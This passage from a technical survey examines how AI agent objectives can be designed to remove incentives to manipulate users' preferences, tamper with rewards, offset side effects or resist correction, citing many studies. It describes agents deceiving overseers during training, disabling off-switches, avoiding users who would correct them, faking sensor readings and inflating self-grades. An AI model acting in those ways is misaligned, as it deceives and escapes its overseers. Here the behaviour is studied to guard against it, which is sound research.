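Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman described in 2021. A mobile game matches each new player with a stronger opponent. The new player loses, then buys a weapon like the one that beat them. A sword and a flashy mace are equally good, but the sword costs $5 and the mace $20 (illustrative prices). The designers want to stop the matching agent from distorting players' opinions of the weapons, so they score each match by what the player would buy if their ranking hadn't changed.

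This works if the opponent's weapon changes only the player's ranking. But a player who loses to a mace also learns how to use one. In the agent's data, players who faced a sword know about swords, rank the two weapons equally and buy the cheaper one, while players who faced a mace know about maces, rank the mace higher and buy it. The data include no players who know about maces but still rank the weapons equally, and the new objective depends on that case.

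Two models fit the data equally well. If the ranking determines purchases, this player spends $5, and the agent gains nothing by choosing an opponent with a mace. If knowledge determines purchases, the player spends $20, and the agent keeps promoting the mace because knowledge acts as a proxy for the ranking. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* contains a similar warning that the lack of an incentive over one variable means little if another variable can act as its proxy.

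More varied data might not help much. The few players who face a mace and keep their old ranking may be unusual, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose everyone's opponents based on how the artist behaves. And if knowledge determines purchases, the agent's predictions are correct. It promotes the mace because of what players learn, and their rankings shift as a side effect.

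Holtman replied that the diagram should have an arrow between knowledge and rankings, since one affects the other, and a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases. For example, an opponent who steals all of a player's possessions makes them buy replacements, whatever they think of maces. Designers can then protect knowledge in the same way as the ranking. Protecting both also makes the counterfactual less strange, because players who haven't yet had a match have both their original knowledge and their original ranking.

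The reply works for this example, but only because the designers know which second variable to protect. Each new protection also removes a legitimate way to increase sales, such as teaching people to play well. Holtman observes that if designers kept adding protections, they might as well choose opponents at random.

### Influence that people would welcome

Blocking a path prevents honest influence as well as manipulation. Sahbane and colleagues demonstrate this in two small games. In the first, an agent is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an opponent wants to attack only if the agent is weak. The agent earns 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. A weak agent earns 2 by defending as a bluff but only 1 by retreating, so it learns to bluff. When the designers remove the agent's influence on the opponent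 from training, only the point for the suitable action is left, so a weak agent retreats honestly.

In the second game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message to another player, who bets on the number. The agent normally earns points if the bet is right, but one time in ten it would earn more from a particular wrong bet. When the path through the other player is blocked, the agent's messages can't affect its score, so it learns nothing and the other player has to guess.

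A "shield" did better. It starts with an honest policy and replaces it only with a higher-scoring policy that a test finds non-deceptive in every possible situation. This method produced the best honest policy in both games, but it requires an honest policy to start from and a definition of deception that a program can check. Checking every situation may also be impractical outside games this small.

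Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that people want some of their preferences to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that got no reward for changing his tastes would have no incentive to help. They propose that recommenders learn which changes people would welcome and ask before making them. They also recognize that this could fail, because a recommender might first change which preferences people want to have and then change their tastes with their consent.

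### Blocking every path through another agent

A more sweeping design treats every other agent's decisions as protected. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Hubinger and Shimi, 2021) describes this design, called "lonely" causal decision theory. The agent starts from causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best effects. It then cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions.

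The agent still needs to predict what others will do, so it averages over a fixed prior (a starting estimate) of its own behavior. Suppose a guard opens a door 90 percent of the time if asked and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If the agent's prior puts a 50 percent chance on asking, it expects the guard to open the door half the time whether or not it asks. It therefore has no reason to ask, and Hubinger and Shimi accept this loss of ability.

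In return, they want an agent that never deceives its overseers. Suppose misbehaving during training earns an agent 1 point and ends the game, while misbehaving after release earns 4. An agent that plans ahead but can't tell which stage it is in has reason to behave well at least some of the time, since this may get it released. An LCDT agent believes its behavior can't affect the overseer's decision about release. Misbehaving would still earn it points after release, so it always misbehaves, and its developers find out during training.

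Hubinger and Shimi think LCDT would be most useful for imitation. The agent might be rewarded for matching the answer of an imagined person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Its answer directly affects the match, so it still has reason to predict well. Unlike an ordinary causal agent, it has no reason to alter its model of the person to make them easier to predict. For other work, the source of the reward matters. Holtman notes in a comment that if people give the reward, every policy looks equally good to an LCDT agent, while a reward from a sensor could still guide it.

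### Burned kites and rewired buttons

Most of the objections come from the discussion below *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. Joe Collman imagines an LCDT agent that can burn a person's kite and gives itself a 10 percent prior chance of doing so. If it considers burning the kite, it predicts that the kite will be gone, but also that the person has a 90 percent chance of still being able to choose to fly it. In Holtman's picture, the agent predicts that the person will hold a loose string and mime flying the kite. The model can still score this world, but the score may be absurd. Hubinger accepts the inconsistency because it arises only when the agent makes a decision, and the agent keeps all the causal arrows when it learns about the world.

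Cutting the arrow from the agent's action to a person's choice still leaves the agent able to change the consequences of that choice. Suppose somebody presses button A with probability 0.9 and button B otherwise, and the agent earns a point only from what B does. The agent can raise its expected score from 0.1 to 0.9 by swapping the buttons' wires, without influencing which button the person presses. It has no reason to hide the swap, since it doesn't believe hiding it would affect anybody. But Collman warned that if developers train away every case they notice, they may be left with an agent that rewires buttons in ways they don't notice. Shimi replied that LCDT is meant only to make bad incentives visible in training, not to settle what developers should do about them.

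An LCDT agent will also accept any amount of harm that affects its score only through other agents' decisions. For a tiny gain, it might delete itself to free up disk space, because it assumes its future self will produce the same output regardless. Hubinger answered that developers would see this in training and could correct it. Collman doubted that they could find an agent that consistently behaved well in training, since almost any real-world task has side effects on people.

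The protection also requires the agent's model to label people as agents. If it represents a person as a large collection of neurons, none of which is an agent, LCDT cuts nothing and the agent can manipulate the person as before. Imitation can have the opposite problem, because an accurate simulation of a person may contain parts that count as agents. An LCDT agent would then misjudge the effects of adjusting its own simulation. Hubinger agreed that this was a concern. He hoped the agent could simulate people without creating agents inside itself, but thought this might be impossible to do efficiently.

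Whether the agent pursues long-term plans depends on its prior over its own later actions. Suppose starting a factory loses the agent 1 point, and the finished factory is worth 10. The agent starts building if its prior gives more than a 10 percent chance that its later self will finish, even though it doesn't believe that starting makes finishing any more likely. A prior that it will do nothing after the present moment would rule out such plans, but as one commenter pointed out, it would also keep the agent from gathering background knowledge or thinking a problem through in stages.

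## What should a blocked variable be assumed to do instead?

An agent that ignores its effect on a person still has to assume something about how that person will behave. That assumption can change which item the agent chooses, as with the recommender that flattered its readers.

Suppose a chess site's recommender is choosing an article to show readers four weeks from now. Today 20 percent of readers prefer advanced articles and the rest prefer beginner articles, and readers click only on the kind they prefer. The designers don't want the recommender to manipulate these preferences, so when they score the recommender, they set the preferences by intervention. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to choose the imposed values. Designers can freeze the preferences, let them follow a simple rule, or simulate how they would develop under a default policy they trust.

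| Imposed preferences | Share preferring advanced articles | Higher-scoring article |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at today's values | 20% | Beginner |
| Rule: the share rises 10 points a week | 60% | Advanced |
| Simulated under random recommendations | 45% | Beginner |
| Simulated under a course designed by coaches | 70% | Advanced |

### Freeze, rule or simulation

Write z_t for the protected variable now, s_t for the rest of the current state, and z̄ for the value imposed n steps from now. The three options are

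$$\begin{aligned}
\text{frozen:}\quad & \bar z = z_t \\
\text{rule:}\quad & \bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t) \\
\text{default policy:}\quad & \bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t),
\end{aligned}$$

where p̂ is the designers' rule and π̄ the default policy. If π̄ were the agent's own policy, the last line would describe ordinary training, and the incentive would return. The imposed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly.

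Freezing a variable at its current value requires only a record of that value, and it works if the variable would hardly have changed anyway. But if a person's preferences are frozen this way and the person then changes, the agent serves preferences the person no longer has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. If Bob is already a believer when the designers record his preferences, the agent keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he later lost interest on his own, the agent would draw him back in, because it would still score everything by the recorded preferences.

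A rule lets the variable change, but designers have to know how it tends to develop naturally. The chess site might estimate its figure of 10 points a week from old records. If an earlier recommender was pushing readers towards advanced articles when those records were made, the rule carries that influence into the new objective.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the simulated policy the most principled option. It is also the most demanding, since designers need a model of how people would respond to recommendations that nobody made. They must also trust their choice of default policy, because the coaches' course would produce very different readers from the random articles.

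### Preferences that drift under every recommender

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three options in a simulation with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommended articles and learned from users' clicks. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and users grew more interested in whatever the networks showed them. Every so often, copies of the highest-scoring networks replaced the lowest-scoring ones.

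The researchers protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, on the view that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. To decide which networks to copy, they calculated scores with preferences frozen at their initial values, with each user's favorite topic growing slightly more popular at every step, or with preferences simulated under random recommendations.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three options slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. The simulated policy did slightly better than the other two. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

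Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics again and again, which strengthens their interest in them whether or not the recommender gains from it. Context swapping, an earlier method that moves recommenders between groups of users, showed the same effect. It slowed learning at first, so preferences drifted less, but later it made recommendations more accurate and drift increased.

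The three options performed so similarly that the experiment gives little help in choosing between them. Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't measure whether users ended up better off, because they didn't know which preferences users ought to have.

### What people would have come to like anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use "natural preference shifts" as a baseline. Ideally, these are the ways users' preferences would change if they could see and absorb all available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such users, so the researchers substitute users who receive random recommendations.

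They then train a recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well the items users choose match their actual, initial and natural preferences. In a simulation, ordinary long-term training scored 7.49 on actual preferences, but only −0.08 on initial preferences and −1.09 on natural ones. Training on all three gave 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, but the chosen items matched users' initial and natural preferences much better.

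Since actual preferences remain in this objective, the recommender still has an incentive to influence them.

Random recommendations also shifted the simulated users' preferences, but in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Random selection removes the recommender's choices, but what users see still depends on what the catalog contains. If three-quarters of a site's articles are about one opening, a random feed will mostly be about that opening.

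### When the counterfactual world branches off

Designers must also choose when the imagined world separates from the real one. In the formulas above, it separates at the current step, so the baseline includes anything the agent has already changed. If recommendations move a reader's opinion by 1 point a day as a side effect, the baseline on day 100 starts from an opinion that has already moved 99 points. A baseline that separates on the first day would exclude those 99 points, along with everything else the reader has learned since.

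Researchers have studied this choice most closely for side-effect penalties. These subtract points when the state of the world, s, differs from a baseline state, s′:

$$r - \beta\, d(s; s').$$

Here r is the task reward, d measures the difference, and β sets the size of the penalty. Like a path-specific objective, the penalty needs a baseline.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

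The next example combines two of Krakovna and colleagues' test cases with a third from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). A robot earns 10 points for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Another belt carries a dish of sushi that a customer is about to eat. To reach the belts, the robot has to open a door, and the wind will then knock over a lamp unless the robot shuts the door again. Taking the sushi away, putting the vase back and shutting the door each take time worth 1 point.

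With the first two baselines, the robot loses 3 points for each object (sushi, vase or lamp) that ends the day in a different condition from the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, it loses 3 points whenever an action changes how an object will end up, compared with doing nothing at that moment. The designers want the robot to save the vase, shut the door and leave the sushi alone.

| Baseline | What the robot does | Its score | Score for the desired behavior |
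|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Saves the vase, shuts the door, takes the customer's sushi | 8 | 6 |
| Inaction from the start | Saves the vase, shuts the door, puts the vase back to break | 8 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction | Saves the vase, leaves the door open, lets the lamp break | 4 | 0 |

The sushi was uneaten at the start, so under the starting-state baseline the robot gives up 1 point to avoid losing 3. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, because the robot blocks a change that it didn't cause. In their 2020 paper, they give a formal test that removes the task reward and checks whether any policy scores higher than the default one. Here, doing nothing would lose 6 points, since the sushi gets eaten and the vase breaks, while saving both and shutting the door would lose only 2.

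If the robot had done nothing from the start, the customer would have eaten the sushi, so the inaction baseline gives the robot no reason to take it. But the vase would have broken, so once the robot has collected its 10 points, it can avoid a 3-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting.

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot loses 3 points for opening the door and 3 for saving the vase. By then the lamp will fall if the robot does nothing, so the broken lamp has become the default. If the robot shut the door, it would lose 1 point for the time taken and another 3 for changing what happens to the lamp.

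### What the experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested the two belts separately in 2018. The starting-state baseline made the agent take the sushi under two of the three measures of difference. The inaction baseline led to offsetting under most versions of the penalty, and the stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

Turner and colleagues measure difference by what the agent could still achieve. They give it a set of auxiliary goals, and Q_i(s, a) is the most it could earn on goal i after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is

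$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The goals can be random because breaking a valuable machine affects many goals at once. In one of the tests, even five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. With a stepwise baseline and a model for looking ahead, the agent passed all five grid tests. The version with a starting-state baseline stopped a pallet it should have left alone, and the version with an inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on its belt. But none of the five tests required the agent to undo something it had started, so the problem with the open door couldn't show up in them.

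### Saving the vase and shutting the door

Looking ahead fixes a flaw in the simple stepwise penalty, which compares only the next moment, when the lamp is still standing whether or not the robot has opened the door. Turner and colleagues instead imagine the agent doing nothing for several more steps and compare the outcomes, so the robot loses 3 points for opening the door. If it could climb through a window and lose only 2 points, it would. But looking ahead gives it no reason to shut a door that it has already opened.

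Another option is to penalize only losses. Under the inaction baseline, the robot could then keep the vase safe without penalty, since a safe vase isn't a loss. But when Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, their agent disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown increased what it could achieve and the penalty no longer covered increases.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) suggests keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. Suppose the robot gets its 10 points only if the vase is still safe at the end of the day. Putting the vase back would now lose the robot 10 points and save it only 3, so it saves the vase, shuts the door and leaves the sushi, for a score of 6.

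Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other damage. Some tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

If designers can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. After the robot lifts the vase, the new baseline contains a safe vase, so the robot has nothing to offset. The designers would still have to look ahead at each restart to give the robot a reason to shut the door before it touches the vase.

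Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph to separate the two cases. An arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase intact", but not to the lamp. The penalty could then stop the agent from reversing consequences of its goal while letting it reverse everything else. The proposal works for tasks with a distinct goal, and Lindner and colleagues leave other tasks as an open problem.

### Is any default neutral?

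All of these repairs assume that designers know what "doing nothing" means. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty would then ignore coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task. Looking ahead has a similar problem. If a robot jumps and the designers imagine it doing nothing afterwards, they will penalize it for a fall even though it planned to land safely. Lindner and colleagues recommend imagining instead that the agent continues with its current policy.

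In a chaotic environment, almost any action can eventually change the weather, so every action looks like a large departure from the world in which the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of events instead of single sequences of events. A robot that crosses a room may change which days it rains next month without changing the probability of rain on any given day.

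Krakovna et al. (2020) say that a baseline should describe what happens by default, which need not be safe or desirable. Its purpose is to keep the agent from taking responsibility for outcomes it didn't cause. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still measures the agent's impact from a designated baseline action, though it adjusts λ while the agent runs to limit how often undesirable outcomes occur.

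For a recommender, doing nothing could mean showing an empty page, a random list or the newest items first, and readers would develop different tastes under each. Even with a well-chosen default, an agent can score harmful influence as good. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Without the agent, he would never pursue this ambition and would go on wanting to be a poet. An agent that scores his life by the preferences he would have had without its influence therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is now miserable.

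Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for people whose preferences can change, and find that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Doing nothing passes this test because it is the standard of comparison. In Bob's case no other policy passes, since one possible Bob wants conspiracy theories and the other doesn't. When no useful policy passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

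## Where should the intervention go when an agent can influence its own reward?

The chess site's recommender can change what its readers like, but it can't change the program that counts their clicks. A more capable agent might be able to change that program too. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the problem in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

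$$R_t = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so θ_d should be 1 and θ_r should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the two values swapped. The user corrects them if the agent passes by. The grid also has two tiles that flip the values when the agent steps on them. An ordinary agent sets both values to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, although the intended values would give it 0.

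### Three ways to tamper

The designers want the agent to earn its reward by changing the state of the world, along the path action → state → reward. Tampering uses other paths:

- action → reward function → reward, as when an agent rewrites the code that computes its score
- action → feedback → reward function → reward, as when an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs one for itself
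- action → sensor → observation → reward, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived

Cutting the arrow from feedback to the reward function would stop an agent from tampering with feedback, but it would also stop people from using feedback to correct mistakes like the swapped values. The designers need an intervention that removes the agent's reason to tamper but still allows corrections.

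### Scoring the future by the present reward function

One placement sets every later reward function to the present one. At step k, the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where S_t is the state at step t, m is the last step and Θ_k is the reward function at step k. An ordinary agent would use Θ_t, which its actions can affect. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves, and call it current-reward-function optimization. Flipping the tiles no longer raises the score, because the agent judges the result by the values it has now.

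But a correction would still change what the agent does later. Suppose that, under the agent's initial values, delivering a rock is worth 10 points, delivering a diamond is worth −10, and walking around the user loses 1 point. If the agent foresees that it will collect diamonds after a correction, passing the user scores −10 and walking around scores 9, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though it will keep collecting rocks whatever happens, passing the user scores 10. It then takes the direct route, the user corrects it, and it collects diamonds from then on.

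So holding only the reward function fixed makes the agent protect any mistakes in it. To make the agent accept corrections, designers must also hold fixed the goal it expects to act on later. Hudson's transformation does something similar by assuming that the agent refuses updates. An agent designed this way won't guard its reward function against accidents either, so Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether accidental changes or blocked corrections would be worse. Designers may make this choice implicitly when they pick a learning algorithm. Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, which may lead it to ignore future changes of goal. Some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm, use the action the agent will actually take, so they may take those changes into account.

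Both agents may still have reason to change the reward function if it affects the world in other ways. For example, if other agents can read it, rewriting it might persuade them to cooperate.

### Planning in an edited world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, turns this placement into a general design. The agent keeps a record of what really happens and learns an accurate model from it. It then builds a second, deliberately inaccurate model, finds the best action in that model, and performs that action in the real world.

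Suppose people can type a new reward function into a terminal, and the current one counts paperclips. In one step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a function that gives it 10^10000 points from then on. If it plans in the accurate model, it types in the new function. Fighting for control of the terminal would be worthwhile even with a 1 percent chance of winning. In the edited model, the current function determines the reward at every later step, so typing in another gains nothing and loses the 10 paperclips the agent could have made. When people enter a correction, the agent builds its next planning model around the new function and follows it.

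Holtman argues that only the imagined agent in the planning model maximizes paperclips, while the real agent performs whatever action is best in that model. On this account, even an agent intelligent enough to recognize that the model was edited would not seize the terminal.

The agent is indifferent only to the terminal's signal, though, and could still turn the terminal's metal into paperclips. Holtman therefore recommends putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap that is easier to get nearby. The planning model also contains people whose terminal has no effect. In Holtman's earlier simulations, these people attacked the agent, much as people might if Taylor's button were stuck, and the attacks in the planning model affected what the real agent did.

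### Choosing a worse result for every reward

An agent that plans as though its goal will never change doesn't prepare for corrections. The car builder, for example, let its ability to make electric cars be destroyed. An agent that is learning its reward function can plan for several possibilities, but it may then try to influence what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer determines which reward function the child will pursue. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor reward function yields 1. The child knows the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother also lowers both rewards by 1.

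| Parent asked | Banker reward | Doctor reward | Reward the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker: 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor: 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because it compares 9 with 1, two numbers from different reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward in this way. They also prove that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

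Now suppose each parent's answer depends on a separate fair coin. The child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so the process is unriggable. But the parents disagree half the time, and the child's choice of parent then decides the career. An uninfluenceable process excludes this too, because the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely reveal those facts. If μ is a possible environment and h is everything the agent has done and seen,

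$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The child's process can't take this form when the coins are separate, because the mother would then say "banker" and the father "doctor" in some environments. If hearing the mother's answer made banking certainly right, and hearing the father's made medicine certainly right, both would be certainly right in the same environment, which is a contradiction. If the parents always agree, the contradiction disappears and asking either one is honest learning.

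### The reward people would have taught

Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent uses the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. This applies the policy counterfactual from the concert example to the reward function. Armstrong and colleagues tested it in a grid with money to the north of the agent and a stethoscope to the south. The agent loses 0.1 points per step, and the father is closer than the mother. Under the default policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward.

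| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Score by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

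In the first case, the ordinary agent knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only after it asks. In the second, it avoids asking because "doctor" would replace an even mixture of the two rewards with the one that yields less. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the right object when it can predict her answer and asks her when it can't.

The agent still has reason to find out what people would have taught it. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate people to learn this. Like the agent with the envelope, it may also ignore real corrections. If its deliveries crack the floor and the user tells it to stop, it can disregard the order when the default policy would have delivered nothing.

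Alternatively, the agent can treat the user's feedback as evidence of what the user wants. In the grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible and ignores sources it doesn't trust. But designers must specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this kind of learning with indifference to changes in the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, people can then replace it with a process that outputs whatever reward function they have installed.

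### Pictures of diamonds

A correct and well-protected reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view then rewards the agent for the fake ones too.

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's remedy of rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it sees. An agent that taped up the pictures itself knows they aren't diamonds. But the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means a 90 percent chance that the diamond has arrived. If further training swaps the order of the two numbers, the same reward function will reward failure. Designers can score future beliefs by the present predictive model, but they must again choose whether the agent considers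 how a new model would affect its later actions. Only an agent that does so has reason to block further training.

Language models can also score well on what they observe while doing the real task badly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of safety grids to text. In one, an agent waters tomatoes but can also make dry ones look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 points based on what it observed and 3.41 based on the true state of the tomatoes, while one version of Qwen3 scored 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't explain the task or the reward, so the gap doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini planned to deceive the sensor. In other grids, training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap.

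### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method called decoupled approval, which lets the agent influence its feedback but changes which action the feedback applies to. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs the first and asks a supervisor, who considers long-term consequences, to rate the second. Training then makes the second action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

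Suppose the supervisor gives 1 point for fetching a diamond and 0 for pressing a button that adds 10 to any displayed rating. The agent currently chooses each action half the time. If it gets ratings for the actions it performs, fetching earns 1 and pressing earns 10, so it learns to press. With decoupling, the extra 10 points appear half the time whichever action the supervisor is rating. Fetching averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns to fetch.

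The general argument uses the policy gradient, a training rule that adjusts the policy in proportion to the score. Let δ(k) be the true rating of the queried action k, c the amount added by tampering, and π(k) the probability of choosing k. Since c depends only on the action performed, which is independent of k, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)].$$

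The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

This protection requires tampering to raise all ratings equally. If the button adds 10 points only to ratings of button-pressing, and the agent presses it with probability p, pressing gets an average rating of 10p while fetching still gets 1. Training then favors pressing once p exceeds 10 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the protection may still hold if the agent rarely takes such actions.

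The method was tested in a 3D game where agents collect apples. The game stores feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. Where the table gives two figures, they are for Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action performed | 26%, 18% | 9.5, 13.4 |
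| Decoupled approval | 12%, 6% | 11.9, 13.7 |
| Reward stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from approval alone. An agent that looks only at the rating of its current action won't travel to reach the blocks, but it moves them if they are on its way. The detector failed because the agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time.

With decoupling, the agent has no reason to secure high future ratings or to block corrections, and its behavior follows the supervisor's ratings for as long as training continues. But it also has no reason to protect the supervisor's ability to give ratings. The supervisor's job is harder too, because they must judge the consequences of actions that nobody performed.

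Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler way to separate the grade from the reward, using two small language models that graded their own work. When the grade was the reward, the models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the reward came from an outside measure and didn't depend on the grade, they still overrated them by about 0.55. Cutting the path from grade to reward therefore removed part of the inflation, and the rest was overconfidence that the reward hadn't caused. Africa and Ting caution that a model more aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

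### Which moment's preferences should count?

When the reward comes from a person's preferences, designers also have to decide when to measure them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until he starts believing them. Showing him one is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his later ones. Suppose the agent shows him one a day for three days, the first theory converts him, and a day without one counts as 0.

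| Preferences used for scoring | Total over three days |
|---|---|
| Those he had at the start | −300 |
| Those he has each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 300 |

Scoring by each day's preferences, roughly as recommenders trained on clicks do, makes the conversion worthwhile from the third day. Scoring by his final preferences makes it worthwhile even on the first day. Carroll and colleagues compare scoring by final preferences to training chatbots on ratings people give after reading an answer, which can reward flattery.

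A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob under daily scoring, since one day of conspiracy theories scores −100. But it would also encourage clickbait, which gets clicks today and loses readers' trust later. Scoring by Bob's initial preferences has the drawbacks of any frozen baseline. Recording his preferences again later may not help, because a converted Bob will say that he wants the conspiracy theories.

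The latest preference is not always the one to follow. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. An agent that accepts every correction places the order, while one that protects its earlier goal refuses, as she first asked. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, finds that methods based on people's choices are poor at explaining why those people changed their minds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through the interaction, so a snapshot of those preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

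Bob's numbers could equally describe a patient who hates physiotherapy until a few sessions teach him to value it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a new story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Designers therefore can't tell from the model alone whether to block the path through a person's preferences, and have to judge which changes to those preferences are legitimate.

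## Should the intervention fall on the act, the policy or the decision procedure?

In the designs so far, the designers score the agent in a world they have altered. An agent also imagines altered worlds whenever it compares its options, to work out what would happen if it chose differently. It can suppose that only its act is different, that it followed a different policy all along, or that its decision procedure gave a different answer.

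Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows how much the placement of the intervention matters. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box beside it contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both. Her past predictions were right 99 percent of the time, and she has already left.

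If the agent intervenes on its act, the prediction does not change. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both gains $1,000 whatever p is.

Now suppose the agent intervenes on its decision procedure, which the predictor also consulted when she modelled the agent. The prediction then changes along with the act:

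$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one box:}\quad & 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000\\
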